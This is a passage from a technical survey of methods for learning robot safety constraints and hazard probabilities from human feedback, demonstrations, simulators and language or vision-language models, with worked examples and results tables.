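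Suppose four trips have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 37, an average of 10. A model that assigns them costs of 0, 1, 2 and 7 ranks them correctly and gives a 99% probability that the third trip is better than the fourth. Further training therefore barely raises the 7, and the learned average stays near 2.5. With a budget of 5, the policy looks safe, but its true average cost is twice the limit. The researchers argue that such uneven costs are common in safety problems because one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to hit something else.

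Their remedy is what they call a dead zone. The learned cost has its boundary between safe and unsafe at 0, and training normally only pushes unsafe trajectories above 0. With a dead zone of width $\delta$, it pushes them above $\delta$ instead:

$$\text{loss for an unsafe trajectory} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - \delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the loss for an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1 rises from 0.31 to 0.69, so training increases that cost more strongly. The table shows the effect in two simulated navigation tasks.

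| Source of the cost | Goal, limit 20: reward, cost | Button, limit 40: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| true cost | 23.5, 20.7 | 9.0, 38.3 |
| comparisons with a dead zone | 23.4, 18.5 | 8.7, 37.5 |
| comparisons without one | 24.3, 27.0 | 9.0, 50.8 |
| RLSF | 5.8, 8.2 | −2.0, 4.3 |

RLSF did far worse here than in its developers' navigation tests, where it had a label for every state. Li and colleagues attribute its excessive caution to learning from segments. This explanation fits the overestimate that Chirra and colleagues predicted.

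The dead zone corrects the average, but the method still doesn't learn how severe each accident was. Neither a comparison nor a safe/unsafe label contains that information, so $\delta$ is in effect an assumption about severity. The policies were unsafe without a dead zone and too cautious with $\delta = 2$. During training, the method adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in new labels. This helps it count unsafe trajectories correctly, but an unsafe trip gets the same label whether it ended in a bruise or a broken leg.

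The row without a dead zone uses the cost model of Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training language models. Safe RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements of how helpful a response is and a separate cost from their judgements of how harmful it is. Labeling text avoids much of the censoring that affects robots, because a person can read a complete harmful response before anyone acts on it. In a small test on a language model with about a billion parameters, adding the dead zone raised the win rate for harmlessness, as judged by another language model, from 76.5% to 82.1%.

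### Disagreement about risk

These methods have had little testing with inconsistent human feedback. RLSF and TraCeS learned from scripts, which label consistently, and Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors. Their results are therefore closer to a best case. Chirra and colleagues did, however, design their questions for people. They ask for a yes or no because earlier research found that people are less consistent when they give numbers, and they define an unsafe segment strictly so that evaluators don't have to rely on their impressions.

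Strict definitions help only when people agree on what an unsafe state is. In the study of driver takeovers, reviewers who labeled the traffic context by hand could disagree even when they had the recording. Suppose three supervisors stop the delivery robot when it comes within 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 metres of somebody. A classifier that learns from all three will output 0.33 at a distance of 1 metre. It does so because one of the three supervisors is more cautious than the others, but an engineer could mistake the output for a 33% chance of a collision. A statistical method that sets its warning threshold from people's stops would mix their different standards in the same way.

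A rule like RLSF's, which assigns a cost only when most labels are "unsafe", is robust to occasional labelling mistakes. If an evaluator overlooks one contact in ten, the other nine are still labelled "unsafe", so contact still has a cost. The same rule discards minority views. If 40% of evaluators consider it unsafe to pass close behind someone, the learned cost of doing so is zero.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study cases where people want different things but agree on safety. They prove that if everyone considers a safety violation worse than any difference in their goals, a single reward learned from everyone's comparisons will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Their experiments supported this, but when people with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured that goal as well as safety.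 They therefore learn a set of behaviours from the comparisons and let the agent combine those, so that it never has to maximise the learned reward.

Their starting assumption is plausible for a fall down the stairs. It is much less plausible for how close a robot may come to a person, because somebody who is blind or walks with a stick may need more room than most. Lin and Brown also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. This proof is not limited to disagreements about goals, so if the people who label the robot's trips are mostly young and steady on their feet, the robot will learn their idea of a safe distance.

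## Inferring the unsafe set from safe demonstrations

People also reveal what they consider unsafe when they do a task themselves. If someone wheels a trolley around a patch of floor when going straight across would have been quicker, that patch was probably off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning relies on this inference. It starts with a known reward and recorded demonstrations by an expert, which is a person or program that does the task well. It then looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up a higher reward.

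### What a detour rules out

Suppose the delivery robot crosses this grid from left to right, moving one column at each step. It can also move up or down one row in the same step, but it loses one point each time it does.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | A | B | |
| Middle row | start | C | D | goal |
| Bottom row | | E | F | |

There are seven possible routes. The straight one, through C and D, scores 0, and the other six score −2.

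An expert who knows which cells are safe goes through A and B, so those two must be safe. The straight route through C and D would have scored two points more, so at least one of them must be unsafe. We can't infer anything about E and F from this trip, because no route through them scores better than the one the expert took. Of the 64 ways to mark the six cells as safe or unsafe, 12 remain possible.

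On a second trip, the expert goes through C and B. This shows that C is safe, so D must be unsafe. E and F could each still be safe or unsafe, and more trips along the same two routes would not rule out any of the remaining possibilities. A trip from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right could help, because an expert who went straight through E and F would show that both are safe.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm divides the space into cells and generates routes that would score better than the expert's. It then searches for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe so that every demonstration stays within safe cells and every better route contains at least one unsafe cell.

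### Maximum-entropy methods

Strict logic cannot say which of the remaining explanations is most likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked them by assuming that an expert usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, the probability of an allowed route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

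$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

Routes through $C$ have probability 0. The number $\beta$ describes how consistently the expert maximises reward. This is the maximum-entropy model, which assumes as little as possible about the expert's choices beyond a preference for reward. Forbidding a cell removes routes from $Z(C)$, which makes the remaining routes more likely. With $\beta = 1$, the expert's two trips have these probabilities:

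| Cells assumed unsafe | Routes left | Probability of both trips |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 0.006 |
| D | 4 | 0.06 |
| D and E | 3 | 0.11 |
| D and F | 2 | 0.25 |

The last explanation fits best, although nothing suggests that F is unsafe. Without a safeguard, forbidding everything the expert did not do always fits best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the fit improves too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty on the size of the forbidden set.

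With only two trips, Scobee and Sastry's usual stopping rule would add F to the unsafe set even if F were safe. More trips help. If only D were unsafe, the model predicts that half of all trips would pass through F, so the chance of 20 trips all avoiding F would be about one in a million. But an expert who goes along the top row out of habit would produce the same 20 trips.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, 100 demonstrations were enough to recover most of the constraints. The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because few sensible routes to the goal would include that move. Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to colleagues' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three others.

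*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from the same formulation. Later methods in this family usually replace the list of cells with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is allowed. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes their training as a loop. A policy learns to maximise reward under the current constraint, then the network updates the constraint by comparing that policy with the expert's, until the two match. In early rounds the estimated constraint is still inaccurate, so the policy may often break the true one during training, even though the demonstrations are safe.

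### Why the learned set includes unrecoverable states

A careful expert avoids both driving onto stairs and approaching them too fast to stop. Safe demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so they cannot show which states are failures and which only make failure unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the unsafe set learned from such demonstrations consists of the failures and all the states from which failure is unavoidable.

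They tested this in simulation with two versions of a car-like robot that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. The algorithm learned from about 200 demonstrations for each version, and it learned a larger unsafe set for the less agile robot. Both learned sets resembled the sets of unrecoverable states that the researchers calculated with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For a very agile robot, the unrecoverable states almost coincide with the obstacle, which may be why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the obstacle itself.

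### Where the expert's path bends

When positions are continuous, the shape of a path can show where it touches a hidden obstacle. A string pulled tight around a pillar is straight except where it presses against the pillar. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea mathematically. If $x$ minimises $J(x)$ subject to $c(x) \le 0$, then under mild assumptions

$$\nabla J(x) + \lambda \nabla c(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0$$

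The expert has supplied the path $x$ and we must infer the constraint $c$, whereas an engineer normally knows $c$ and solves for $x$. If $\nabla J(x)$ is not zero, $\lambda$ must be positive, so $c(x) = 0$ and the path touches the boundary.

Suppose an expert moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 0), and $J$ is the sum of the squared step lengths. Without an obstacle, the best middle point would be (1, 0). At (1, 1) the gradient of $J$ with respect to the middle point is (0, 4), so moving this point down would reduce $J$. The expert's choice not to do so suggests that the boundary passes through (1, 1) and the forbidden region lies just below it.

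A path gives this information only where it touches the boundary. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) therefore choose where each new demonstration starts and ends. They represent the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm finds the most uncertain place on the estimated boundary, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should touch the boundary there.

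This method correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 sample points for a simulated quadcopter with an hourglass-shaped obstacle, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues also report fewer errors than random selection on a real seven-jointed robot arm, but they give no accuracy figure because the arm's space of joint positions is hard to sample.

These demonstrations came from an optimisation program, so they satisfied the KKT conditions far better than a person's movements would. The algorithm also accepted some starting points whose estimated probability of being safe was as low as 30%. This is harmless in simulation, but a human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse to start from such a point.

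### Inventing the routes that the expert rejected

The KKT conditions say little about states far from the expert's path. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, add examples of what the expert could have done instead:

1. A neural network learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. The algorithm takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and randomly alters the expert's actions in 64 ways.
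3. The network predicts where each altered sequence would lead. The algorithm keeps the sequences that would earn more than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward.
4. A second network, which represents the constraint, learns to give these sequences high values on average, while the KKT conditions guide its values on the expert's own path.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, any sequence with a higher total reward than the expert's must break the constraint, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. With learned predictions, 92% to 100% of the sequences the algorithm kept actually broke the constraint.

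The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 broke the constraint in five simulated tasks. The earlier method, ICSDICE, also learned from 200,000 steps of other behaviour that could include violations.

| Robot and limited quantity | ICSDICE | New method, known reward | New method, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
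| one-legged, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| two-legged runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With a known reward, the improvement is large in most tasks. But "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, the researchers used the same 200,000 additional steps, after filtering out those the learned constraint rejected.

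They also tested each part of the method separately. In four of the five tasks, the KKT conditions alone distinguished safe states from unsafe ones little better than guessing. The invented sequences alone ranked states much better, but the resulting constraint rejected all the additional steps. Using both gave a workable boundary. Even then, the evidence about unsafe states comes from assuming that the expert is optimal, since nobody observed a violation.

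### Forty demonstrations from people

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 trips for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with people controlling the robot by keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, without trying to recover the constraint. The agent receives a mix of the normal reward and a penalty of $\ln \phi(s)$, weighted by $\phi(s)$ so that the reward counts more in familiar states and the penalty counts more in unfamiliar ones. When $\phi(s) = 0.1$, the penalty term is about −2.3. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one.

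| Task | People: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Agent that ignores safety: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a goal | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 27.5, 49.2 |
| circling within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29.3 | 58.8, 392.2 |
| pressing a button | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70.1 | 19.5, 299.3 |
| pushing a box | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57.2 | 1.5, 245.4 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92%, but the cost stayed far above the human demonstrators' cost of zero. All four costs exceeded 25, the limit that Ji and colleagues used in this benchmark. In the last two tasks, the agent was safer partly because it made almost no progress on the task.

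Methods that do infer a constraint had mixed results. One reduced the cost in the circling task to 5.5 with almost the same reward as SafeQIL, but its cost in the goal task was 63, which was worse than ignoring safety altogether. Forty demonstrations were therefore not enough for any of these methods to reproduce the demonstrators' caution reliably.

SafeQIL's penalty is closer to García and Fernández's measure of unfamiliarity than to a measure of danger, so the agent also learns to avoid harmless places where no demonstrator drove.

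### When the premises fail

**The reward is known.** Suppose D is safe but carpeted, and the robot loses three points for crossing it. The expert would still take the detour, so the demonstration would look the same as if D were unsafe. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The difference would matter if the robot later had an urgent delivery, which might justify crossing a carpet but not falling down the stairs.

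The last column of Zhang and colleagues' table shows the effect of errors in the reward. With a learned reward, violations rose to between about two and six times their previous level, and in two tasks they exceeded those of ICSDICE. Performance improved when they also trained the reward model to match the true reward's gradients, but that requires knowing the true reward. Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in their walking experiment by learning the reward from people who crossed the same floor without an obstacle. This method doesn't work for hazards that can't be removed, such as a staircase.

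**The expert is near-optimal.** A detour is stronger evidence of a constraint when the expert rarely takes one without a reason. In the grid, an unconstrained expert would avoid the straight route on 1.5% of trips with $\beta = 3$, 45% with $\beta = 1$ and 83% with $\beta = 0.1$. A single detour is therefore strong evidence at $\beta = 3$ but almost no evidence at $\beta = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used a simpler version of their method to estimate one position limit from a single demonstration. The true limit was −3.0, but the estimate for one robot was −2.05, which would wrongly forbid some safe positions. They link the error to a demonstration that fitted the KKT conditions poorly.

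Scobee and Sastry's method assumes that the expert is safe, so one careless trip through D is enough to mark D as safe, even if 99 other trips avoid it. But removing the careless trips makes the expert look safer than they are.

In an example from *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid and has a 20% chance of moving at random at each step. The expert's policy, which is optimal for the true reward, has a 24.6% probability of entering the unsafe cells within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations entered them. At that rate, the chance of even 100 safe trips in a row is less than one in a trillion, so the demonstrations must have been selected from the expert's safe trips.

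The learner had to infer the reward from these trips. It learned to value the goal but treated the unsafe cells much like their neighbours, and its policy had an 82.6% probability of entering them. Zhou and Li then told the algorithm which cells were unsafe and gave it trips into those cells as negative examples. The probability fell to 19.0% under a limit of 20% and to 4.2% under a limit of 5%. The grid is small, and a learner that already knew the reward might have done better, but the example shows that thousands of safe demonstrations can produce a policy far more dangerous than the expert's.

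A learned unsafe set may not transfer well to another vehicle, because its unrecoverable states depend on the expert's vehicle. Qadri and colleagues show that a set learned from a slow-turning robot makes an agile one needlessly cautious. A set learned from a very agile robot suits a slower one better, provided that the slower robot trains with its own dynamics and so learns to brake earlier. A program that only stopped the slower robot at the edge of the set would act too late.

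A constraint such as "stay a metre from any stair edge" might still apply in another building, unlike "cell D is unsafe". Scobee and Sastry's method can learn constraints on features such as distance from a stair edge, but only if someone lists those features first.

### From a set to a hazard probability

Many of these methods produce a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for a hazard probability. In Qadri and colleagues' analysis, the ideal classifier compares how often a state appears under the learner's policy, $\rho_L(s)$, and under the expert's, $\rho_E(s)$:

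$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

If the learner spends 10% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the score is 2.3. A standard classifier trained on balanced data would assign the state a 91% probability of coming from the learner. Neither number measures the chance of an accident, because the score could be the same whether the expert avoided a fatal drop or a wet floor that causes one slip in a thousand crossings.

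To calculate a hazard probability, an engineer would treat the learned set as the unsafe set and specify a policy, a horizon and the transition probabilities. Zhou and Li could calculate hazard probabilities of 24.6% and 82.6% because they knew the unsafe cells and the transition probabilities. If the learned set includes unrecoverable states, the result is the probability of reaching a state from which a vehicle like the expert's could not recover.

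The hazard estimate must also account for uncertainty about the unsafe set. Suppose the delivery robot is in C and heads for B, but has a 10% chance of slipping into D. If D is certainly unsafe, the hazard probability is 0.10. After only the expert's first trip, D was unsafe in 8 of the 12 remaining combinations. If all 12 are equally likely, the estimate falls to 0.10 × 8/12, or about 0.067. The estimate is lower only because the engineer knows less about D, so it is more informative to report the probability of slipping and the probability that D is unsafe separately than to multiply them. If the demonstrations include only successful trips, the 10% slip rate must also come from another source, because whoever selected them left out the trips on which the robot slipped into D.

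## Labels generated by simulators, learned models and vision-language models

An engineer can estimate the missing slip rate in a simulator, where the robot can slip into D as many times as needed. The simulator can also produce hazard labels directly. The engineer resets it to a chosen state, runs the policy from there many times, and counts the runs that reach the unsafe set. Waymo replays driver takeovers in a similar way, starting from a recorded moment.

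### Counting failures from a chosen state

If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the estimated hazard probability is $\hat p = k/n$, for the policy and horizon that the engineer simulated. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the delivery robot starts one metre from the stairs and falls in 5 of 100 simulated runs. The estimated probability of a fall is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.02. This estimate is meaningful only if the runs differ by chance. If the floor never changes and the pedestrians follow a script, all 100 runs give the same result, so the engineer has to decide what varies between runs and how often.

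Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes far more runs. To get a standard error of 10% of the estimate, a simulator must produce about 100 failures, which takes about $100/p$ runs, where $p$ is the hazard probability. That is 2,000 runs for a probability of 0.05 and 10 million for 0.00001. If each run simulates a one-minute trip, 10 million runs take 19 years of simulated driving, or a week on 1,000 computers running in real time. These runs cover only one starting state.

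A critic can be trained without an accurate estimate for every state. With 10,000 runs, an engineer can start 100 from each of 100 states or one from each of 10,000. A label from a single run is either 0 or 1, so it is very noisy, but it is right on average, and a neural network smooths out the noise across similar states. Spreading the runs out usually makes sense because it covers more situations. Repeating runs from the same state is worthwhile where a precise estimate matters, such as at the start of a trip.

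### Making rare failures common

Suppose the robot falls only if a person steps into its path, which happens on one trip in 1,000, and its wheels then slip as it swerves, which happens one time in 100. The probability of a fall is 0.00001 per trip. With importance sampling, the engineer makes both events much more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{trip } i \text{ fails}], \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{true probability of the events in trip } i}{\text{their simulated probability}}$$

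If each event happens half the time in the simulator, a quarter of the trips end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of $(0.001/0.5) \times (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004$. With 250 falls in 1,000 trips, the estimate is $250 \times 0.00004 / 1{,}000 = 0.00001$, and its standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 33 million trips for the same precision.

This saving depends on knowing how falls happen. Suppose low sun sometimes blinds the camera, causing a fall on one additional trip in 100,000. The true probability is then 0.00002, but 1,000 trips have only a 1% chance of including such a fall. The engineer will almost certainly report half the true figure, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the missing falls. The estimate also depends on the assumed rates, so if people step out twice as often as the engineer thinks, the first kind of fall is twice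 as likely as estimated.

An adversarial search can find causes that the engineer overlooked. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a virtual worker into simulated robot cells and rewarded it for getting hurt. Every 0.2 seconds, the worker chose one of 36 combinations of walking and bending, which allows about 2.8 trillion sequences of eight choices. The software also checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot. A state counted as unsafe if the worker and robot touched while the robot was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the body part touched.

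The search builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and returns more often to the promising branches. A sequence that ended without a dangerous collision lost points, but fewer if it came close to one. People who had not worked on the method designed six robot cells, each with one deliberate flaw. In one cell, two robots worked side by side with separate laser scanners, and a worker could enter one zone and reach across to the robot that was still running. The guided search needed 69 attempts on average to find this flaw, while random actions needed 174. Over ten runs in each of the six cells, random actions missed the flaw seven times and the guided search missed it once, when it settled on a milder collision below the force limit.

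These results show how a failure can happen but not how likely it is. The virtual worker was trying to get hit, so a critic trained as if its behaviour were typical would greatly overestimate the danger. A search can find which events to simulate more often, and importance sampling can then estimate their probability, but only if we know how often real people behave as the virtual worker did.

### When the simulator is wrong

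More runs reduce the sampling error but leave errors in the simulator untouched. Friction is a simple case. A robot that locks its wheels at speed $v$ slides a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot slides 0.23 metres if $\mu$ is 0.5 and 0.57 metres if it is 0.2. Suppose the simulator uses the first value and the real floor is wet enough for the second. If the robot locks its wheels 0.4 metres from the stairs, it stops in time in every simulated run and goes over the edge in reality. Ten thousand runs would all give the same wrong label.

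Errors in simulating people's behavior tend to affect the estimated probability of an accident more than the estimate of where it becomes unavoidable. If simulated pedestrians fail to step aside in 1% of encounters and real ones in 5%, the true collision rate in those encounters is five times the estimate. The ranking of states by risk may still be correct if people behave the same way everywhere, but it will be wrong if, for example, they are slower to step aside near the stairs.

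Errors in modelling contact mainly affect estimates of severity. A simulator can determine from geometry whether two objects touch, but the force also depends on stiffness, padding and direction. Huck and colleagues estimated force from the robot's speed but ignored its direction, so a contact could count as unsafe even if the robot was moving away from the worker. A cost that records only whether contact occurred avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. Contact errors also matter when one object pushes another, since they can change whether a nudged stack of boxes stays up.

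Engineers often vary uncertain quantities such as friction between simulation runs. The resulting label averages over wet and dry floors, so it combines random variation in outcomes with uncertainty about friction. Storing the friction value with each label makes it possible to separate them.

In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) propose generating such data from a list of hazards. An engineer first lists everything worth protecting, without ranking it, and then works out how each item could be harmed. This process might have identified the glass doors that the delivery robot's designers left out. A simulator then produces thousands of variations of each harmful scenario and labels them automatically.

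Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. The simulator can measure this distance exactly, so the labels contain no sensor error. But they record whether the robot followed the rule, and the rule is only a proxy for the chance that a child knocks something off. A can 9 centimetres from the edge of a heavy table gets the same label as one 1 centimetre from the edge of a wobbly table. Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiments, so the benefit of such labels remains untested.

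### Asking people about imagined behaviour

When nobody can write a rule for the harm, a person can judge simulated behaviour instead. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, described an early method of this kind, called ReQueST. A program first learns how actions change the world, from random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It then invents four kinds of trajectory for the person to judge:

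- ones on which several learned reward models disagree
- ones with a high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the models wrongly favour
- ones with a low predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- ones that differ most from earlier examples

The person gives every step a reward, and a neural network learns to predict these rewards. The agent starts acting in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the predictions.

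In a simple navigation test, agents were trained from one corner of a square and tested from the opposite corner, close to a trap. Methods whose questions covered only the agent's actual behaviour never learned about the trap, because the agent quickly found its goal and stopped exploring. Their agents crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test episodes. With ReQueST, the crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as the number of questions grew, and the agent reached its goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. ReQueST also did better than the other methods in a racing game that the agent saw as images.

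Simulated users gave all the answers in these tests, so the results don't show how well people can judge imagined behaviour. People can also judge only what the learned model can depict. If a model's training data contains only safe driving, with no examples of a car entering a ditch, it might show the car gliding across. Leike and Reddy found that the program had to balance realistic questions against informative ones, and that the best balance depended on the task. The learned reward, like RLIF's training signal, mixes progress with danger.

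ReQueST is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still generate violations instead of waiting for them to happen, and they require less human work.

### Planning a way back

Pflueger and Everett's method replaces human judgement with a planner. It accepts an action only if the planner finds a way back from the next state. The planner simulates many action sequences and looks for one that ends within a set distance of the starting state.

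A successful plan shows that the state is recoverable, as far as the simulator is right, but a failed search may only mean that the planner tried too few sequences or stopped too soon. In the room with fifteen obstacles, the states that the strict setting wrongly rejected were on average 0.30 units from the nearest obstacle or wall. With the looser setting, the average was 0.08 units, so most of its errors were close to real hazards.

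Pflueger and Everett also used the planner to check an agent's actions during training. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart but earned more reward for letting the pole lean. In another, a robot had to get past a sinkhole. The table compares the planner with a safety oracle that was given the true limits and with two earlier methods that had to learn what was reversible.

| Safety check | Cart and pole: reward, episodes with a violation | Sinkhole: reward, episodes with a violation |
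|---|---|---|
| none | 542, 77.3% | 959, 4.6% |
| learned estimate of reversibility | 539, 35.1% | 968, 4.0% |
| learned policy for returning to the start | 120, 58.5% | 376, 6.1% |
| safety oracle | 538, 0% | 782, 0% |
| planned way back | 534, 0% | 843, 0% |

The planner did about as well as the oracle, even though it received no explicit list of unsafe states. But it planned with the exact dynamics of the environment, which no real robot has. Knowledge of the limits can also enter indirectly, as it does in the cart-and-pole task. A pole that leans 13° might still be recoverable, but it counts as a permanent failure because the episode ends at 12°. The planner can detect this failure only if its simulator also stops at 12°, so someone must already have put that limit into the simulator.

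### A cost function written by a language model

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot whose records contain almost no violations, perhaps because operators stopped it before every collision. As with the takeovers described earlier, ordinary methods then learn to treat the states just before each stop as harmless.

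Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. Several neural networks learn from the recorded data how actions change the state.
2. A language model receives the meaning of each state variable and a description of the safety rule in words. It writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
3. The software tests this function on up to 100 known violations, all of which it must flag. It must also flag a share of the safe data that lies within a chosen range. If it fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again.
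4. Starting from recorded states, the software simulates a few steps of the current policy with some random variation. It keeps the trajectories in which the cost function finds a violation.
5. A safety critic based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability learns from these trajectories and the recorded data. When the networks disagree about the next state of a simulated trajectory, the critic uses the most dangerous prediction.

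The strict cost function compensates for errors in the learned dynamics, which build up with every simulated step. In PROCO, a positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. If a violation is certain after $t$ steps, Xue and colleagues' lower limit on the learned value becomes

$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min} + \gamma^t h_{\max} - \gamma^t\, t\, K\delta$$

Here $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the values for safe and unsafe states, $\delta$ measures the error of the dynamics model, and $K$ measures how much that error affects the expected violation. With $h_{\min} = -1$, $h_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.65 for a violation three steps away, so the critic must classify the state as unsafe. At ten steps, the limit is −0.10, which is too low to guarantee this. If the cost function also marks the area around an obstacle as unsafe, the simulated violation comes sooner,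 before the errors have grown too large.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and trained them on 17 simulated tasks, after removing all violations from the data. The table gives averages on a scale where a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Existing method | Without PROCO: reward, cost, safe tasks | With PROCO: reward, cost, safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38, 6.99, 2 of 17 | 0.19, 1.44, 8 of 17 |
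| CAPS | 0.38, 4.96, 1 of 17 | 0.11, 0.69, 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50, 10.70, 0 of 17 | 0.14, 0.60, 15 of 17 |

PROCO cut the average cost by 79% to 94%, but it also cut the reward by at least half. With FISOR, the agents earned rewards between −0.03 and 0.08 in the four button-pressing tasks, so they were safe partly because they achieved very little.

Further tests support the explanation for the strict cost function. Safety was poor when the language model wrote a function that was no stricter than the rule, or when the function was not tested on data. Simulating more steps made no clear difference in the speed-limited tasks, where the dynamics were easier to learn, but reduced safety in the navigation tasks. The language models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe policies.

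The 100 known violations are a weak test of the cost function. Even if they are independent and the function flags them all, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it misses less than about 3% of similar violations. The evidence is weaker if the language model revised the function after seeing earlier results. PROCO also needs state variables with known meanings, such as distances and speeds, which a camera-based robot may not have.

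### Asking whether an image shows a failure

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. An engineer could describe the harm in words and ask the model whether a camera image shows it, without supplying a list of state variables. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on images from simulated manipulation tasks, in which a robot arm moved groceries and bowls around a table.

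To collect the images, they ran an existing policy 5,000 times with a book, a milk carton and a wine bottle in or near the robot's path. With no safety filter in use, 88.6% of the runs contained at least one violation. They then chose 250 images of failures and 250 of safe moments, using the simulator's records as the ground truth. An image counted as a failure if an object to avoid had toppled, or if the arm, or anything it held or pushed, was touching that object. Each model received one view of the scene and one from the robot's wrist, the names of the objects to avoid, and a detailed definition of failure.

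The researchers also asked which of two images was safer, where guessing would be right half the time, and whether a sequence of ten images, covering about one second, contained a failure.

| Model | Accuracy on single images | Failures caught | Safe images recognised | Safer image chosen | Failures caught in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 37.6% |
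| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 51.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 5.8% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 53.6% | 9.2% | 98.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.4% | 30.0% | 74.8% | 54.4% | 23.3% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 50.8% | 1.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
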